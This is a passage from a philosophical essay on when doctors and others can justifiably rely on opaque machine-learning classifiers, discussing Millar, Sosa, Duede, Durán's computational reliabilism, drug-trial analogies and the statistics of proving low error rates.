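Nurses learn their patients' temperatures from thermometers, though nobody thinks a thermometer recognises fever. Millar discusses cases like this in *Knowledge and Reasons for Belief*, and they may be a better comparison for classifiers than the quetzal is. On one common account, the nurse reasons that thermometers like this one match the patient's temperature and that this one reads 38 degrees, so the patient's temperature is 38 degrees. She would then need good evidence that such thermometers match the patient's temperature. Millar thinks she only needs to have mastered the technique of taking temperatures with a thermometer. She is committed to thinking that properly used thermometers give correct readings, but she doesn't need evidence of her own that they do.

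The general premise may even be false. Millar imagines a community in which a certain style of house shows that a police officer lives there. Unknown to the residents, people who aren't police officers live in houses of the same style in other communities. A resident who believes that every such house belongs to an officer is mistaken, but by ordinary standards he can still tell by looking at a house of that style in his own community that an officer lives in it.

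People who learn things in this way are aware of what they are going by, unlike Mr Truetemp, who just finds himself with opinions. Someone who judges from marks on a road that a vehicle has skidded, for example, is aware that she is going by the marks. Millar suggests that she may be entitled to do so simply because such marks in her surroundings nearly always come from skids, and she has learned that they do, perhaps from someone else.

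By this standard, a radiographer could learn from a classifier that a patient has pneumonia without knowing anything about neural networks or having read a single test result. Her hospital would need to have taught her what the label means, and the label would need to be nearly always right for the hospital's patients. Most of the responsibility therefore falls on whoever decides what to teach her. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the classifier begins to fail, she will go on applying the same technique with the same confidence. Millar's conditions determine whether she knows the patient has pneumonia, but they don't give the hospital a way to check that they are met.

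Many classifiers also fall short of "nearly always". Millar holds that evidence good enough for knowledge must clinch the matter, meaning that the evidence would not be there if the claim were false. In the two-hospital example, 32% of the "pneumonia" labels are right at the first hospital and 79% at the second, so the label isn't clinching evidence at either. The "no pneumonia" labels at the first hospital are right 99.4% of the time, but 95% of the patients there don't have pneumonia anyway.

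Some philosophers are less strict than Millar. *Knowing Full Well from Testimony?* (2019) presents two kinds of case in which someone seems to know what she has been told, even though her belief could easily have been false. Still, hardly anyone would say that a doctor knows a patient has pneumonia because of a label that is wrong two times in three. She can nevertheless have good reason to use the label to decide which X-rays to read first.

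A label also gives the doctor less to work with than a skid mark does. Millar explains that when people seem to learn a lot from very little, they actually have a lot to go on. Someone who can tell from wet streets that it has rained can distinguish this wetness from the kind street cleaners leave, even if she can't list the differences. A doctor who sees only "pneumonia, 0.9" can't make a similar distinction, because a mistaken 0.9 looks exactly like a correct one. She can look for more detail in the X-ray, but then she is using her own ability to check the classifier. A thermometer also shows only a number, and people rely on it because of what they or someone they trust knows about thermometers.

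### What the user has to know about the source

Relying on a classifier is in one respect more like being told something by another person than like reading a thermometer, since the person may have done some recognising herself. Bell, in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes modelling AI systems as people who testify, without claiming that they literally testify. The comparison is useful partly because it shows what a classifier's user lacks.

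Millar gives the example of a departmental secretary who phones him at home to say that a student urgently wishes to see him. He then knows that a student does. This requires the secretary to be highly reliable about such things and him to be attuned to her reliability. He thinks he is attuned because experience has trained him to pick out which of the things people tell him he can accept, not because he has evidence for some rule about secretaries. He may rightly believe someone on one topic and not on another.

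A doctor might become attuned to a classifier in much the same way. After a year of finding out how her cases ended, she could have learned to discount its positive labels for patients with old scarring. But a doctor in a busy emergency department may never find out how her cases ended. She would also get few of the cues a colleague might give, such as hesitating or saying that an image is too poor to read. A classifier gives no such warning unless its designers have provided for one.

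Sosa's distinction between *animal* and *reflective* knowledge helps to identify what else she could rely on. A person has animal knowledge when she gets something right through competence rather than luck. Reflective knowledge also requires her to understand that her competence is reliable and that the circumstances suit it. A review of Sosa's *Knowing Full Well* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his related condition on performances in general, that a performance is "fully apt" only if its success derives sufficiently from the agent's own assessment of her chances.

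Ximena can have animal knowledge of quetzals without reflecting on how good she is at spotting them. A classifier's user depends more on reflection, because the competence that produced the label isn't hers. Sosa compares people under hypnosis to puppets, whose movements display some powers of their own although someone else is in control, and Mattey reports that Sosa generally thinks this isn't enough for knowledge. A doctor who repeats whatever appears on the screen is in a similar position, but she can contribute a judgement about when to rely on it. Millar would more readily credit a radiographer with knowledge if she had learned the technique from competent colleagues, but at least one of those colleagues must have made that judgement.

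To trust the classifier's judgement with good reason, a doctor needs to know which categories it distinguishes, how often it errs in each direction, which kinds of patients and machines its testers used, and whether today's patient is one of those kinds. She must also have no defeaters, meaning reasons that undermine her trust in the judgement. A recall notice for her classifier would be one, even if her own copy worked perfectly. None of this requires knowing how the network works internally, though that knowledge might help her decide whether it can handle today's patient.

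It isn't obvious how anyone first comes to know that a source is reliable. Wright (2011), in *Frictional Coherentism*, quotes Sosa's statement of this problem as a dilemma. If a source can give you knowledge only when you already know it is reliable, you seem unable to start, since you would need perception to check perception. If you don't need to know this first, you could apparently use a source to establish its own reliability. A doctor might see that the classifier has labelled a patient "pneumonia", conclude that the patient has pneumonia, and count the label as correct. After doing this for a hundred patients, the doctor would conclude that the classifier had been right every time.

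Nobody should accept that record. But the dilemma, which is hard to escape for perception and memory, is easier to escape for classifiers, because doctors can compare the labels with laboratory cultures, CT scans and the later course of the illness. They can therefore demand evidence of reliability without arguing in a circle, as long as whoever decides which labels were right doesn't rely on the classifier.

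*The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* takes a more pessimistic view of a doctor who uses an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return. The paper argues that several things together undermine her knowledge: the system is opaque, such systems can malfunction, she can't check whether its outputs are correct, and the stakes are high. Her inability to check seems to matter a great deal. Without making the system any less opaque, the hospital could regularly compare its predictions with patients' later outcomes, which would give it some chance of detecting a malfunction, though perhaps too late for this patient.

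### Duede on instruments and experts

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, concludes that scientists' reliance on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) has a different basis from their reliance on either instruments or human experts. He accepts that relying on such networks can be justified, but argues that a good test score alone isn't enough to justify it, partly because networks that score equally well can behave very differently in use.

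He divides instruments into two sorts. The first sort, which includes the Geiger counter, uses a physical process. A particle passing through the gas in the counter's tube frees an electron, which frees others, and the cascade produces a charge that the device detects. Once people have established the conditions in which such an instrument works, they can rely on it before they understand it, because the physical process doesn't depend on their understanding. Astronomers in the seventeenth century didn't know how their lenses magnified, and alchemists used litmus centuries before anyone knew about pH. Computer simulations are the second sort. They carry out procedures that people have designed from principles they can justify. Nobody can check every step of a large simulation, but people can inspect the mathematics behind it.

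In Duede's view, a trained network belongs with neither. It computes its output as a mathematical function of its input, not through a direct causal connection to the world. Although anyone can write the function down, nobody can say which principles it implements or where they would stop applying.

The causal part of Duede's argument isn't convincing for X-rays. Pneumonia makes part of the lung denser, the denser tissue absorbs more radiation, the detector records the difference, and a computer turns the recorded values into a score. This is a causal process, and a digital thermometer also computes its reading. But Duede is right that thermometers and classifiers differ in an important way. Mercury expands with heat in the same way in every hospital, and temperature varies along a single dimension, so a few checks at known temperatures are good evidence of how a thermometer will perform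 at others. X-rays vary in too many ways to list, and the pattern a network has learned may have little to do with lungs. Success in a test is therefore much weaker evidence of how a classifier will perform on new cases, though the difference is one of degree.

Duede's case against treating networks as experts depends on a distinction between two kinds of reason. *First-order* reasons are the evidence and reasoning that support a claim. *Higher-order* reasons are reasons to think that somebody has good first-order reasons. A physicist who can't follow a proof may accept the theorem because the mathematician is well regarded and other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. Duede thinks this is acceptable only because somebody has the proof. He quotes John Hardwig's view that a chain of appeals to authority must end with a person who has the evidence.

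Duede argues that even if a network has reasons of some kind, nobody can evaluate them. Heatmaps and similar methods estimate how the output would change if the input changed, and people must then infer what the network was responding to. Scientists don't normally have to work out a colleague's reasons by estimating how she would have answered a different question.

This describes mathematicians well, but not chick sexers. Hatcheries relied on the sexers' results without asking for their reasons, and researchers had to infer what the sexers were responding to, partly from their mistakes. Crooked Timber (2026) makes the more general point that human minds are often opaque to each other and sometimes to themselves. Most patients can't evaluate a radiologist's reasons any better than a network's, and Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that our relation to certain opaque systems may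 resemble a layperson's relation to an expert.

Duede could reply that another radiologist can evaluate them. She can often point to a cloudy patch, and a colleague can dispute that it is there or that it means pneumonia. With a classifier, the appeals to authority end with the people who tested it, who have evidence that its labels are mostly right but can't say why it gave this patient this label. Defenders of reliability evidence and defenders of mechanistic understanding disagree about whether that is good enough, and Duede's comparison doesn't settle it. He expects the justification to come from studying networks by observation and experiment, including interpretability techniques that he calls promising but not yet robust, and he regards this as a new basis for reliance. Some of that work, such as testing networks on altered images, already counts as reliability evidence.

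### What stands behind a human expert

People usually have reasons to trust a radiologist beyond her good record. She trained for years alongside people who learned the same methods, so her colleagues know roughly how she should read an image and can notice when she reads one differently. Koskinen describes similar safeguards in science, where researchers document their work so that other experts can check it if necessary, partly because researchers aren't fully aware of their own background assumptions.

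People can also hold a radiologist responsible. Koskinen argues that scientists have to trust their colleagues to be honest and careful, and to make acceptable value judgements. When they use an instrument, they trust its designers, who understand it and can answer for it. Koskinen worries that nobody understands an opaque AI system well enough to answer for it as a designer would.

*Of opaque oracles* replies with the example of AlphaFold2, a network that predicts protein structures. The paper argues that what matters is that tests have compellingly established the network's reliability for a given context, and that people can trust the researchers who ran them. *Living with Uncertainty* argues that developers can be responsible for opaque systems, and that some uncertainty about conclusions is inevitable even in entirely human science. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) also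 defends AlphaFold's predictions as scientific knowledge, drawing on Alexander Bird's view that scientific knowledge needn't be in any individual's mind.

The replies are persuasive about much of what people want from accountability. A company can answer for testing its classifier on too few patients, selling it to hospitals unlike those in the tests, or ignoring complaints. Some of the value judgements can also be traced to people, such as whoever chose how heavily to penalise missed cases during training and whoever set the threshold at the hospital. But the company may be unable to explain why the classifier missed one patient's pneumonia. Her family might reasonably want an explanation, and a radiologist who had missed it could sometimes give one.

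People's familiarity with the ways experts go wrong is harder to replace. Radiologists get tired, and after finding one abnormality they may overlook a second. Their colleagues know these failings from their own work, and a hospital can plan shifts and second readings around them. Classifiers can fail in ways that nobody would think to guard against. Koskinen's example is a printed patch designed by Tom Brown and colleagues (2018), which looks to a person like a small, round jumble of colours. The image classifiers they attacked tended to label any photograph containing the patch "toaster", whatever else was in it. Brown and colleagues found this weakness by trying to make the classifiers fail. It isn't entirely clear why the patch works, but developers who know about it can test for it.

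## The case for reliability without understanding

Developers can test an image classifier for the toaster weakness just by adding the patch to some photographs and reading the labels. Some philosophers think outside checks can be enough to justify relying on a classifier. They disagree about how much checking this takes and what people have to check besides the classifier.

### Getting to know a classifier by using it

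The least demanding view is that interacting with a black box is enough to trust it. A user becomes attuned to the classifier, as Millar is to his secretary, by finding out which of its answers were right. A dog handler learns in much the same way which of her dog's signals to act on, and nobody expects her to explain how a dog's nose works first.

The user can also choose which cases to test. A radiologist might keep forty X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, including some patients with old scarring, some images from a portable scanner, and a few pairs that differ only in exposure. She could run them through the classifier to learn which differences change *p* and which don't. She would start to predict its answers, and whenever a prediction failed, she would know she had misjudged the classifier.

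This is plausible for an app that sorts holiday photographs, where mistakes do little harm and the user sees them at once. In a hospital, forty X-rays are unlikely to include a mistake that happens once in five hundred cases. The radiologist's confidence may also grow faster than the evidence justifies. Her first patients would bear the risk while she learned, and a colleague who joined the department later would have to start again. Interaction can give somebody good reason to trust a classifier, but a hospital needs evidence that it can collect before the classifier is used on patients and pass on to new staff.

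### Justified by transparency or by reliability

Computational reliabilism requires much more than interaction. Durán and Formanek defended it for computer simulations, and Durán's *Beyond Transparency* (2026) extends it to machine learning. Durán contrasts two definitions of when a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output.

According to the definition by transparency, she is justified just in case two conditions hold:

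1. Someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached that output.
2. She has reasons or other support for believing that the algorithm really took that path.

According to the definition by reliability, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system produced it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true most of the time, and Durán's sense of "true" includes outputs that are scientifically valid or represent something correctly. To make a system reliable, people must specify, code, implement and maintain it in line with a range of *reliability indicators*.

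Few defenders of transparency would accept their definition as it stands. If a program labels patients "pneumonia" whenever their surname begins with P, anyone who has read its one line of code meets both conditions but has no reason to believe the label. The path also has to be a good one, and an obvious test is whether it usually leads to the truth, which is the reliabilist's own standard. A defender of transparency could answer that a good path runs through features with a stable connection to pneumonia, such as fluid in the lung, and that people can judge this only if they can see the path.

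The definition by reliability is odd in the opposite way. It doesn't require the doctor to know anything, so it counts even Norman's counterpart, who knows nothing about the classifier she follows, as justified. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, seem to want more, since they argue that an algorithm's reliability gives physicians *reasons* to trust its results. The indicators therefore help to make a system reliable and also help people to find out whether it is.

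Following the philosopher William Alston, Durán treats reliability as a *propensity* to be right over an appropriate range of cases, whether or not they have come up, rather than just a track record. A classifier can have a good record through luck, or because its testers happened to choose easy images. It can also be reliable before anybody has used it. The track record is evidence of the propensity, which matters to a hospital because it will use the classifier on future patients. Durán does not address which range of cases is appropriate. That question is part of what philosophers call the generality problem, which Buijsman examines for machine-learning systems.

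### Durán's three types of indicator

Durán introduces the indicators with the example of a microscope. People trust it because its makers applied the laws of optics, the observer knows what she is looking at, and a community of scientists can assess what she reports. Duede would object that trust in a trained network can't be justified by analogy with instruments, but Durán needs the comparison only to show that several ordinary things can support trust together. He sorts the indicators into three types.

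Indicators of *technical performance* include low error rates, good handling of data, and tolerance of changes in the kind of case. Durán gives the example of a system that predicts how a disease will progress. Researchers can compare its predictions with records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. A technique's history of success also counts, since programmers tend to keep methods that work and drop those that fail. Durán's example of failure is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients radiation overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, its operators were not trained to respond to them, and it had no backup mechanism to stop a software fault from doing harm. Someone could have noticed each of these defects before any patient was hurt.

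Indicators of *computer-based scientific practice* concern how far a system draws on established knowledge and on people who have it. Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, which searches biomedical data and research papers for promising drugs. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Its developers had built in a graph of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs. Durán imagines a second version that suggests the same drug from correlations alone, an approach he calls "just a bunch of data analysis". He thinks researchers would not be justified in believing that suggestion until they had connected it with what else they knew about COVID-19 and run some clinical trials.

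Expert choices can also limit where a system works. Durán thinks they explain why IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did poorly abroad after doing well in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local clinicians' best diagnosis. He concludes that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another. The clinicians in those countries could instead have been wrong, but it is hard to believe that most of them were.

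Indicators of the *social construction of reliability* come from how a community examines a system's outputs and accepts or rejects them. After BenevolentAI's suggestion appeared, the physician Ennio Favalli warned that baricitinib blocks signals that cells use to defend themselves against viruses, so some patients might catch infections more harmful than COVID-19. The researchers largely agreed, and work on the drug continued with a clearer idea of who should not take it. According to Durán, this debate helped make the system's outputs trustworthy by determining which errors people could tolerate and how much evidence they needed.

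Durán doesn't say how to weigh the indicators against each other. He holds that none is decisive, that their importance varies with the context, and that a better indicator can displace an existing one. Two hospitals could therefore go through the same list and reach opposite conclusions. For example, the pneumonia classifier CheXNet did well in a technical test, and radiologists helped judge it. But nobody built a theory of lungs into the network, so it resembles the correlations-only version of BenevolentAI. By his standards, much would depend on how clinicians interpreted its labels. He concedes that this shifts some of the reliability from the system to the people who interpret its outputs.

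### A classifier of "criminal" faces

Durán's most striking example is a classifier that did well in tests but that he thinks nobody should have believed. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs. Around 1,120 showed people without criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network labelled each face "criminal" or "non-criminal" from features such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth, and it scored 0.954.

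That score is an area under the ROC curve, the same kind of measure reported for the flock of pigeons. If someone picks one photograph at random from each group, 0.954 is the probability that the network gives the higher "criminal" score to the person who was convicted or wanted. Durán treats it as an accuracy and says that the network was right about 95% of the time. But accuracy depends on the chosen threshold, and the area under the curve covers every possible threshold. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, and the groups were the same size, an area of 0.954 would mean about 88% correct at the best threshold. A program that called everybody "non-criminal" would have classified 61% of these photographs correctly.

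Wu and Zhang also retrained the network after assigning the labels at random, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance. This suggests that the original score didn't come from a flaw in the procedure that would have produced high accuracy with any set of labels, and so that the two groups of photographs really did differ. It doesn't show how they differed, or whether the difference had anything to do with crime. Wu and Zhang went further and announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals", according to which the faces of law-abiding people resemble one another more than criminals' faces do.

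Durán rejects this for several reasons. Researchers can produce a high score by choosing data and tuning settings, and a bad theory can score well, as Ptolemy's model of the planets did. His main reason is that the two categories have no connection with criminal psychology, social research on crime, or the law. He concludes that Wu and Zhang aren't justified in believing from facial features that somebody is a criminal, however accurate their network is.

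Durán also presents the case as one where transparency doesn't help. He argues that Wu and Zhang defend the network's outputs by pointing to its own functions, which is circular. But an area under the curve compares the outputs with labels from outside the network, so it measures the network's track record without explaining how the network works. If Wu and Zhang had known which features the network relied on, they might have had reason to doubt it. Durán acknowledges in a footnote that a supporter of post-hoc explanation could make a similar point. The example therefore shows the weakness of relying on a single score more clearly than it shows any weakness in transparency.

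Durán's verdict may not rest on reliability. By his definition, the belief is unjustified only if the network is unreliable, which means that its outputs would not be true most of the time. Whether they would be depends on what "criminal" means. In the data, it meant that a court had convicted the person or that the police wanted him, which is a matter of fact that the network could get right often or seldom. Durán doesn't show that it would usually be wrong about new people, though he doubts that it would score as well on a larger and more varied set of photographs. If "criminal" instead means that somebody is by nature the criminal type, there may be no fact for the network to get right. The problem would then be the category, and it would be just as serious for a fully transparent program or a policeman who judged by faces.

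The social construction of criminality, which Durán stresses, can't be the whole problem. Conviction also depends on laws and institutions, yet a clerk with access to court records can say very reliably who has a conviction. Those records stay connected with convictions when the law changes. The network has only a person's face, which doesn't change when a legislature abolishes an offence and people stop being convicted of it.

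This suggests a better argument for Durán's verdict, one that a reliabilist can use. Nothing known about crime gives reason to expect a link between the curve of a mouth and a conviction that would hold across countries, decades and legal systems. So the difference the network found is probably specific to those photographs and those two groups of people, and the network is unlikely to have the propensity to be right elsewhere. This argument uses background knowledge about the category and needs no knowledge of the network's internal workings. But if the network kept succeeding in one country after another, Durán's definition would seem to require him to call its outputs justified, since it makes reliability sufficient for justification. His claim that the belief is unjustified regardless of accuracy is right if he means accuracy on the photographs at hand, but not if he means accuracy everywhere.

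Even then, nobody should hand such a system to the police. Durán and Jongsma hold that reliable results are necessary but not sufficient to justify what a physician does with them, and *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* distinguishes moral from epistemic justification in machine learning generally.

### Three challenges to computational reliabilism

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, names three problems for the view: how warrant passes from reliability indicators to the output, whether anyone can judge a device's reliability without considering its internal features, and opacity about errors.

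Warrant is whatever makes a belief well supported. Most indicators of reliability concern something other than the classifier's output, which raises the question of how warrant is transmitted to that output. A respected laboratory with careful programmers and well-tested software could still train a network on X-rays with the wrong labels. It isn't clear how the good qualities of the people and the tools support the judgement that a particular patient has pneumonia.

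Durán and Formanek have part of an answer. They require a "retrospective reliability chain", in which the sources that credit a simulation with reliability must be reliable themselves. A laboratory's reputation would count only if laboratories with that sort of reputation mostly produce good systems. This could start a regress, since the reputation then needs support of its own, but independent checks on the labels can end it, as with Sosa's dilemma. The indicators therefore differ in how directly they support the classifier's judgements. A comparison with confirmed diagnoses tests a sample of the judgements the doctor wants to rely on. Careful programming supports them only if it generally leads to correct labels, and researchers would have to establish that by counting how often it does. Durán's account would be stronger if it included this distinction.

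The challenge about internal features starts from the fact that a device works well or badly because of what is inside it. A classifier gets pneumonia right because of its weights, and writing better reports about it would not make it reliable. A reliabilist can agree that the weights make the classifier reliable. She says that people can still know it is reliable without knowing what the weights do, just as they can know that a bridge is sound by driving loaded lorries over it.

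This reply is sound, but it doesn't quite fit Durán's list, because some of his indicators, such as the choice of architecture and the inclusion of scientific models, concern the inside of the system. He even mentions the graph that BenevolentAI uses first as a means of making the system transparent and later as a reason for thinking it reliable. He could say that his account requires knowing only what designers built into a system, not how it arrived at a particular output. That distinction is reasonable, but it helps little with a network like CheXNet, whose designers built in hardly any medical knowledge. Nearly all the support for such a network has to come from tests and later scrutiny.

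Opacity about errors is the most serious of the three in practice. If the classifier misses a patient's pneumonia, the hospital may be unable to tell whether the cause was a software fault, an unusual image, or something the network wrongly learned to look for. The hospital then doesn't know whether the mistake will happen again, or to whom. More time or cleverness might not help it find out. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in machine learning doesn't come from the limits of the people trying to understand it, and doesn't change when those limits do.

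Durán accepts that reliable systems make mistakes. If failures persist, he says, the propensity changes and the system eventually counts as unreliable. This is correct by definition, but it does little for the patients harmed, and it assumes that somebody notices the failures. Humphreys raised a related problem about serious errors that are too rare to affect the statistics. A classifier that is wrong once in a thousand cases might be wrong about a harmless shadow or a child's collapsed lung. In a 2025 article, Durán responds to Humphreys by adding epistemological conditions to computational reliabilism that are meant to prevent such errors.

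People can also study a classifier's errors without understanding its computations. If a hospital collects the classifier's mistakes and finds that most came from one scanner, it can stop using the classifier on images from that scanner. This works when mistakes are common enough to collect and share a visible feature. It fails for a rare mistake with no obvious pattern, where someone who understood the mechanism might know something that outside checking would not have revealed in time.

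### Drugs whose mechanisms nobody knows

Doctors already live with this sort of ignorance about many drugs. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and psychiatrists still aren't sure how lithium steadies people's moods. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London used medicine's experience to argue that opacity needn't prevent people from relying on AI. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, set out his argument as a comparison with the development of drugs:

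1. Much of what doctors know about drugs is "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque". It links a drug to a benefit without resting crucially on theory, and often without anyone knowing the mechanism.
2. Medicine nevertheless has ways of establishing which drugs to use, above all the randomised controlled trial.
3. Machine-learning systems are atheoretic, associationist and opaque too.
4. So similar methods may establish which of these systems people can rely on.

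Doctors who think they know a mechanism can do more harm than if they knew of none. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular beats often come before sudden death. The drugs did suppress the beats, but in a randomised trial more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo. Doctors had reasoned from a real mechanism to the wrong conclusion about what would keep their patients alive. A hospital that understood how its classifier responds to haze in the lungs could likewise be wrong about whether using the classifier would help anybody.

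London's comparison with aspirin is strong, but it bears mainly on whether to deploy a classifier and only indirectly on whether to believe its labels. A drug trial compares what happens to patients who receive the drug with what happens to similar patients who don't. CheXNet's test compared the network's labels with those of radiologists and didn't measure patients' health outcomes. To match the evidence for aspirin, researchers would have to assign some patients or hospitals at random to use the classifier and then count recoveries and deaths. Even a successful trial would show only that using the classifier does more good than harm. Unlike aspirin, a classifier produces labels that can be true or false, and the trial wouldn't establish whether a particular patient has pneumonia, which a doctor may want to know.

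Drug trial results also tend to apply more widely than classifier test results. Aspirin is the same molecule everywhere, and human bodies are similar enough for a trial in one city to be good evidence about another, though doctors still have to watch for differences in age and kidney function. A classifier's answers depend on scanners, image settings and local referral habits, which vary in ways unrelated to biology. However, classifiers are in some respects much easier to test. An engineer can submit the same X-ray a thousand times with one detail altered, without risk to any patient, while a doctor can't observe the same patient on the same day both with and without a drug.

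Evidence about drugs also isn't always as free of theory as the argument implies. Ratti and Zuchowski accept that pharmaceutical theory may help at several points in a drug's development, but they hold that a trial's results can be justified without it. They also mention researchers who want knowledge of mechanisms to count as evidence alongside trials. Chemists use what they know about molecules to help decide which ones to test on people. But doctors can prescribe a drug without knowing its mechanism, as they did with aspirin before Vane's work explained how it acts.

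Ratti and Zuchowski claim only a modest role for the analogy. They call it *generative*, meaning that it suggests a way of doing research. They use the philosopher Mary Hesse's account of analogies that support predictions, as when someone infers from the similarities between Earth and Mars that Mars also has life. The success of trials in medicine doesn't support such a prediction about machine learning, because being opaque and atheoretic doesn't *entail* that trials will work. The physicist George Gamow used an analogy generatively when he treated the relation between DNA and proteins as the translation of a four-letter code into a twenty-letter one, and biologists began testing possible codes. Such analogies can fail, as Lord Kelvin's attempt to treat atoms as vortices did, so London's analogy should be judged by whether the research it suggests turns out well.

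### Assessing a classifier together with its conditions of use

The research programme that Ratti and Zuchowski propose begins with London and Jonathan Kimmelman's remark that "drugs alone are not therapeutic agents". A substance helps only at certain doses, in certain patients, for certain conditions. The product of drug development is therefore a body of information about how to use the substance, which they call an *intervention ensemble*. It covers the treatment (dose, timing and other drugs given with it), the population (who should and shouldn't take it) and the outcome (what researchers measured, and for how long). Researchers vary these elements, keep the promising combinations, and find out where the benefit stops.

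Ratti and Zuchowski want developers to produce a *learning ensemble* for each machine-learning system. They draw its three parts from recent guidelines for reporting medical AI research. An ensemble for the X-ray classifier might contain entries like these.

| Part of the ensemble | Possible entry for the X-ray classifier |
|---|---|
| Boundaries of reliability | Adults only; images from two named scanner models; training images from six hospitals, and why the developers chose them; users who have had training on the interface |
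| Performance | Sensitivity and specificity at the recommended threshold, and why the developers report these instead of accuracy |
| Function | Deciding which X-rays a radiologist reads first; evidence that this works; how it fits with clinical guidelines |

Every entry should give people a reason to think that the system will work, or that its developers have avoided a known kind of failure. Training on images from several hospitals, for example, gives a reason to think the system will work, because the network is less likely to have learned the peculiarities of one hospital. Naming suitable users helps avoid a known kind of failure. If only trained radiographers can read the output correctly, a clinic without any will know not to buy the system.

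Ratti and Zuchowski distinguish two kinds of reliability that a good ensemble supports. *Ensemble-reliability* is a system's disposition to give adequate outputs in its original setting, and *use-reliability* is its disposition to do so in a new one. To assess use-reliability, a hospital can compare its own scanners and patients with those in the ensemble's entries, as a physician asks whether her patient resembles those in a drug trial. If Watson for Oncology's American results were as good as they seemed, it would be an example of ensemble-reliability without use-reliability.

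This account goes further than Durán's by expecting people to write down where a system's reliability ends. Durán allows that systems may be only locally reliable, but his indicators don't include a record of those limits. This account also helps explain how warrant reaches the output. In Ratti and Zuchowski's account of medicine, the development process is reliable if it carries useful combinations through to the end and stops useless ones early. A regulator who applied this to classifiers could count how many approved systems later failed, and tighten the process if too many did.

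Deciding what to write down is difficult because most differences between a new X-ray and the training images don't matter. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a system that has learned to identify COVID-19 from cough, fever and loss of smell, symptoms that may become less typical as the virus mutates. They point out that people can foresee the system's decline only if they know it uses those symptoms, or can connect what it has learned with what they know about the disease. So someone who wants to draw the boundaries well needs at least some knowledge of which features the system uses. They can learn a good deal about this by deleting "loss of smell" from a few hundred patient records and counting how many labels change.

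## What a track record can and cannot establish

Altering a few hundred records may be enough to show that a classifier depends heavily on loss of smell, but it is unlikely to reveal a mistake the classifier makes once in a thousand patients. To learn how rare such mistakes are, people have to count right and wrong judgements over many more cases. They can estimate in advance how many cases they need.

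### A run without mistakes

Suppose a hospital tests its X-ray classifier on *n* patients, picked independently of one another, and every label is right. No test of that size could turn out better, but the classifier may still make mistakes. If its true error rate is *p*, it gets one patient right with probability 1 − *p* and all *n* right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The hospital can then ask how high *p* would have to be for a clean run to have had only a 5% chance:

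1. Set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms, which gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

Under the statistical rule of three, a run of 3,000 clean cases supports an error rate below 1 in 1,000, and a bound of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 clean cases. The approximation is good even for fairly small numbers. For a rate of 1 in 100, the rule gives 300 clean trials, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact figure as 299.

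The 5% means that if the error rate were 1 in 1,000 or more, a clean run of 3,000 cases would happen at most one time in twenty. The probability that this classifier's rate is below 1 in 1,000 also depends on what the hospital had reason to believe before the test. A single mistake raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so one error in 3,000 cases supports only the claim that the rate is below 1 in 630.

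The *n* in the formula counts only cases where the mistake could have happened. A classifier can miss pneumonia only in a patient who has it. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, a test on 420 X-rays, the number in CheXNet's test, would include about 21 that show it. Even if the classifier found all 21, its miss rate could still be 13%.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | X-rays needed to test for missed pneumonia at 5% prevalence |
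|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 6 million |

Small tests are also poor at distinguishing one low error rate from another. Kaur writes about tests designed to provoke harmful answers from AI models, but the same arithmetic applies to X-rays. Suppose a supplier claims to have halved an error rate of 1 in 100. A run of 520 cases without an error is nearly 14 times as likely if the claim is true as if the rate is unchanged. If the old rate was 1 in 1,000, the same run is only 1.3 times as likely. Kaur concludes that tests of ordinary size can provide a lot of evidence about common failures and very little about rare ones, which seems right.

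Cases also have to be independent to count separately. Ten X-rays of the same patient provide less evidence than X-rays of ten different patients. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a classifier that decides whether to override a self-driving car's planned movement. They regard independence as an approximation at best, because the classifier makes decisions in close succession, often about the same pedestrian or lorry.

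### The limits of testing aircraft software

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for systems on civil airliners. The requirement is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

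Testing can't show that a program meets a target such as one failure in a billion runs. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider a system that fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion, or once every ten billion hours on average. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would expect to wait 114 years. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses the rule of three to show that supporting a one-in-a-billion claim takes three billion runs without a failure, unless someone can rule out most failures by reasoning about the program itself.

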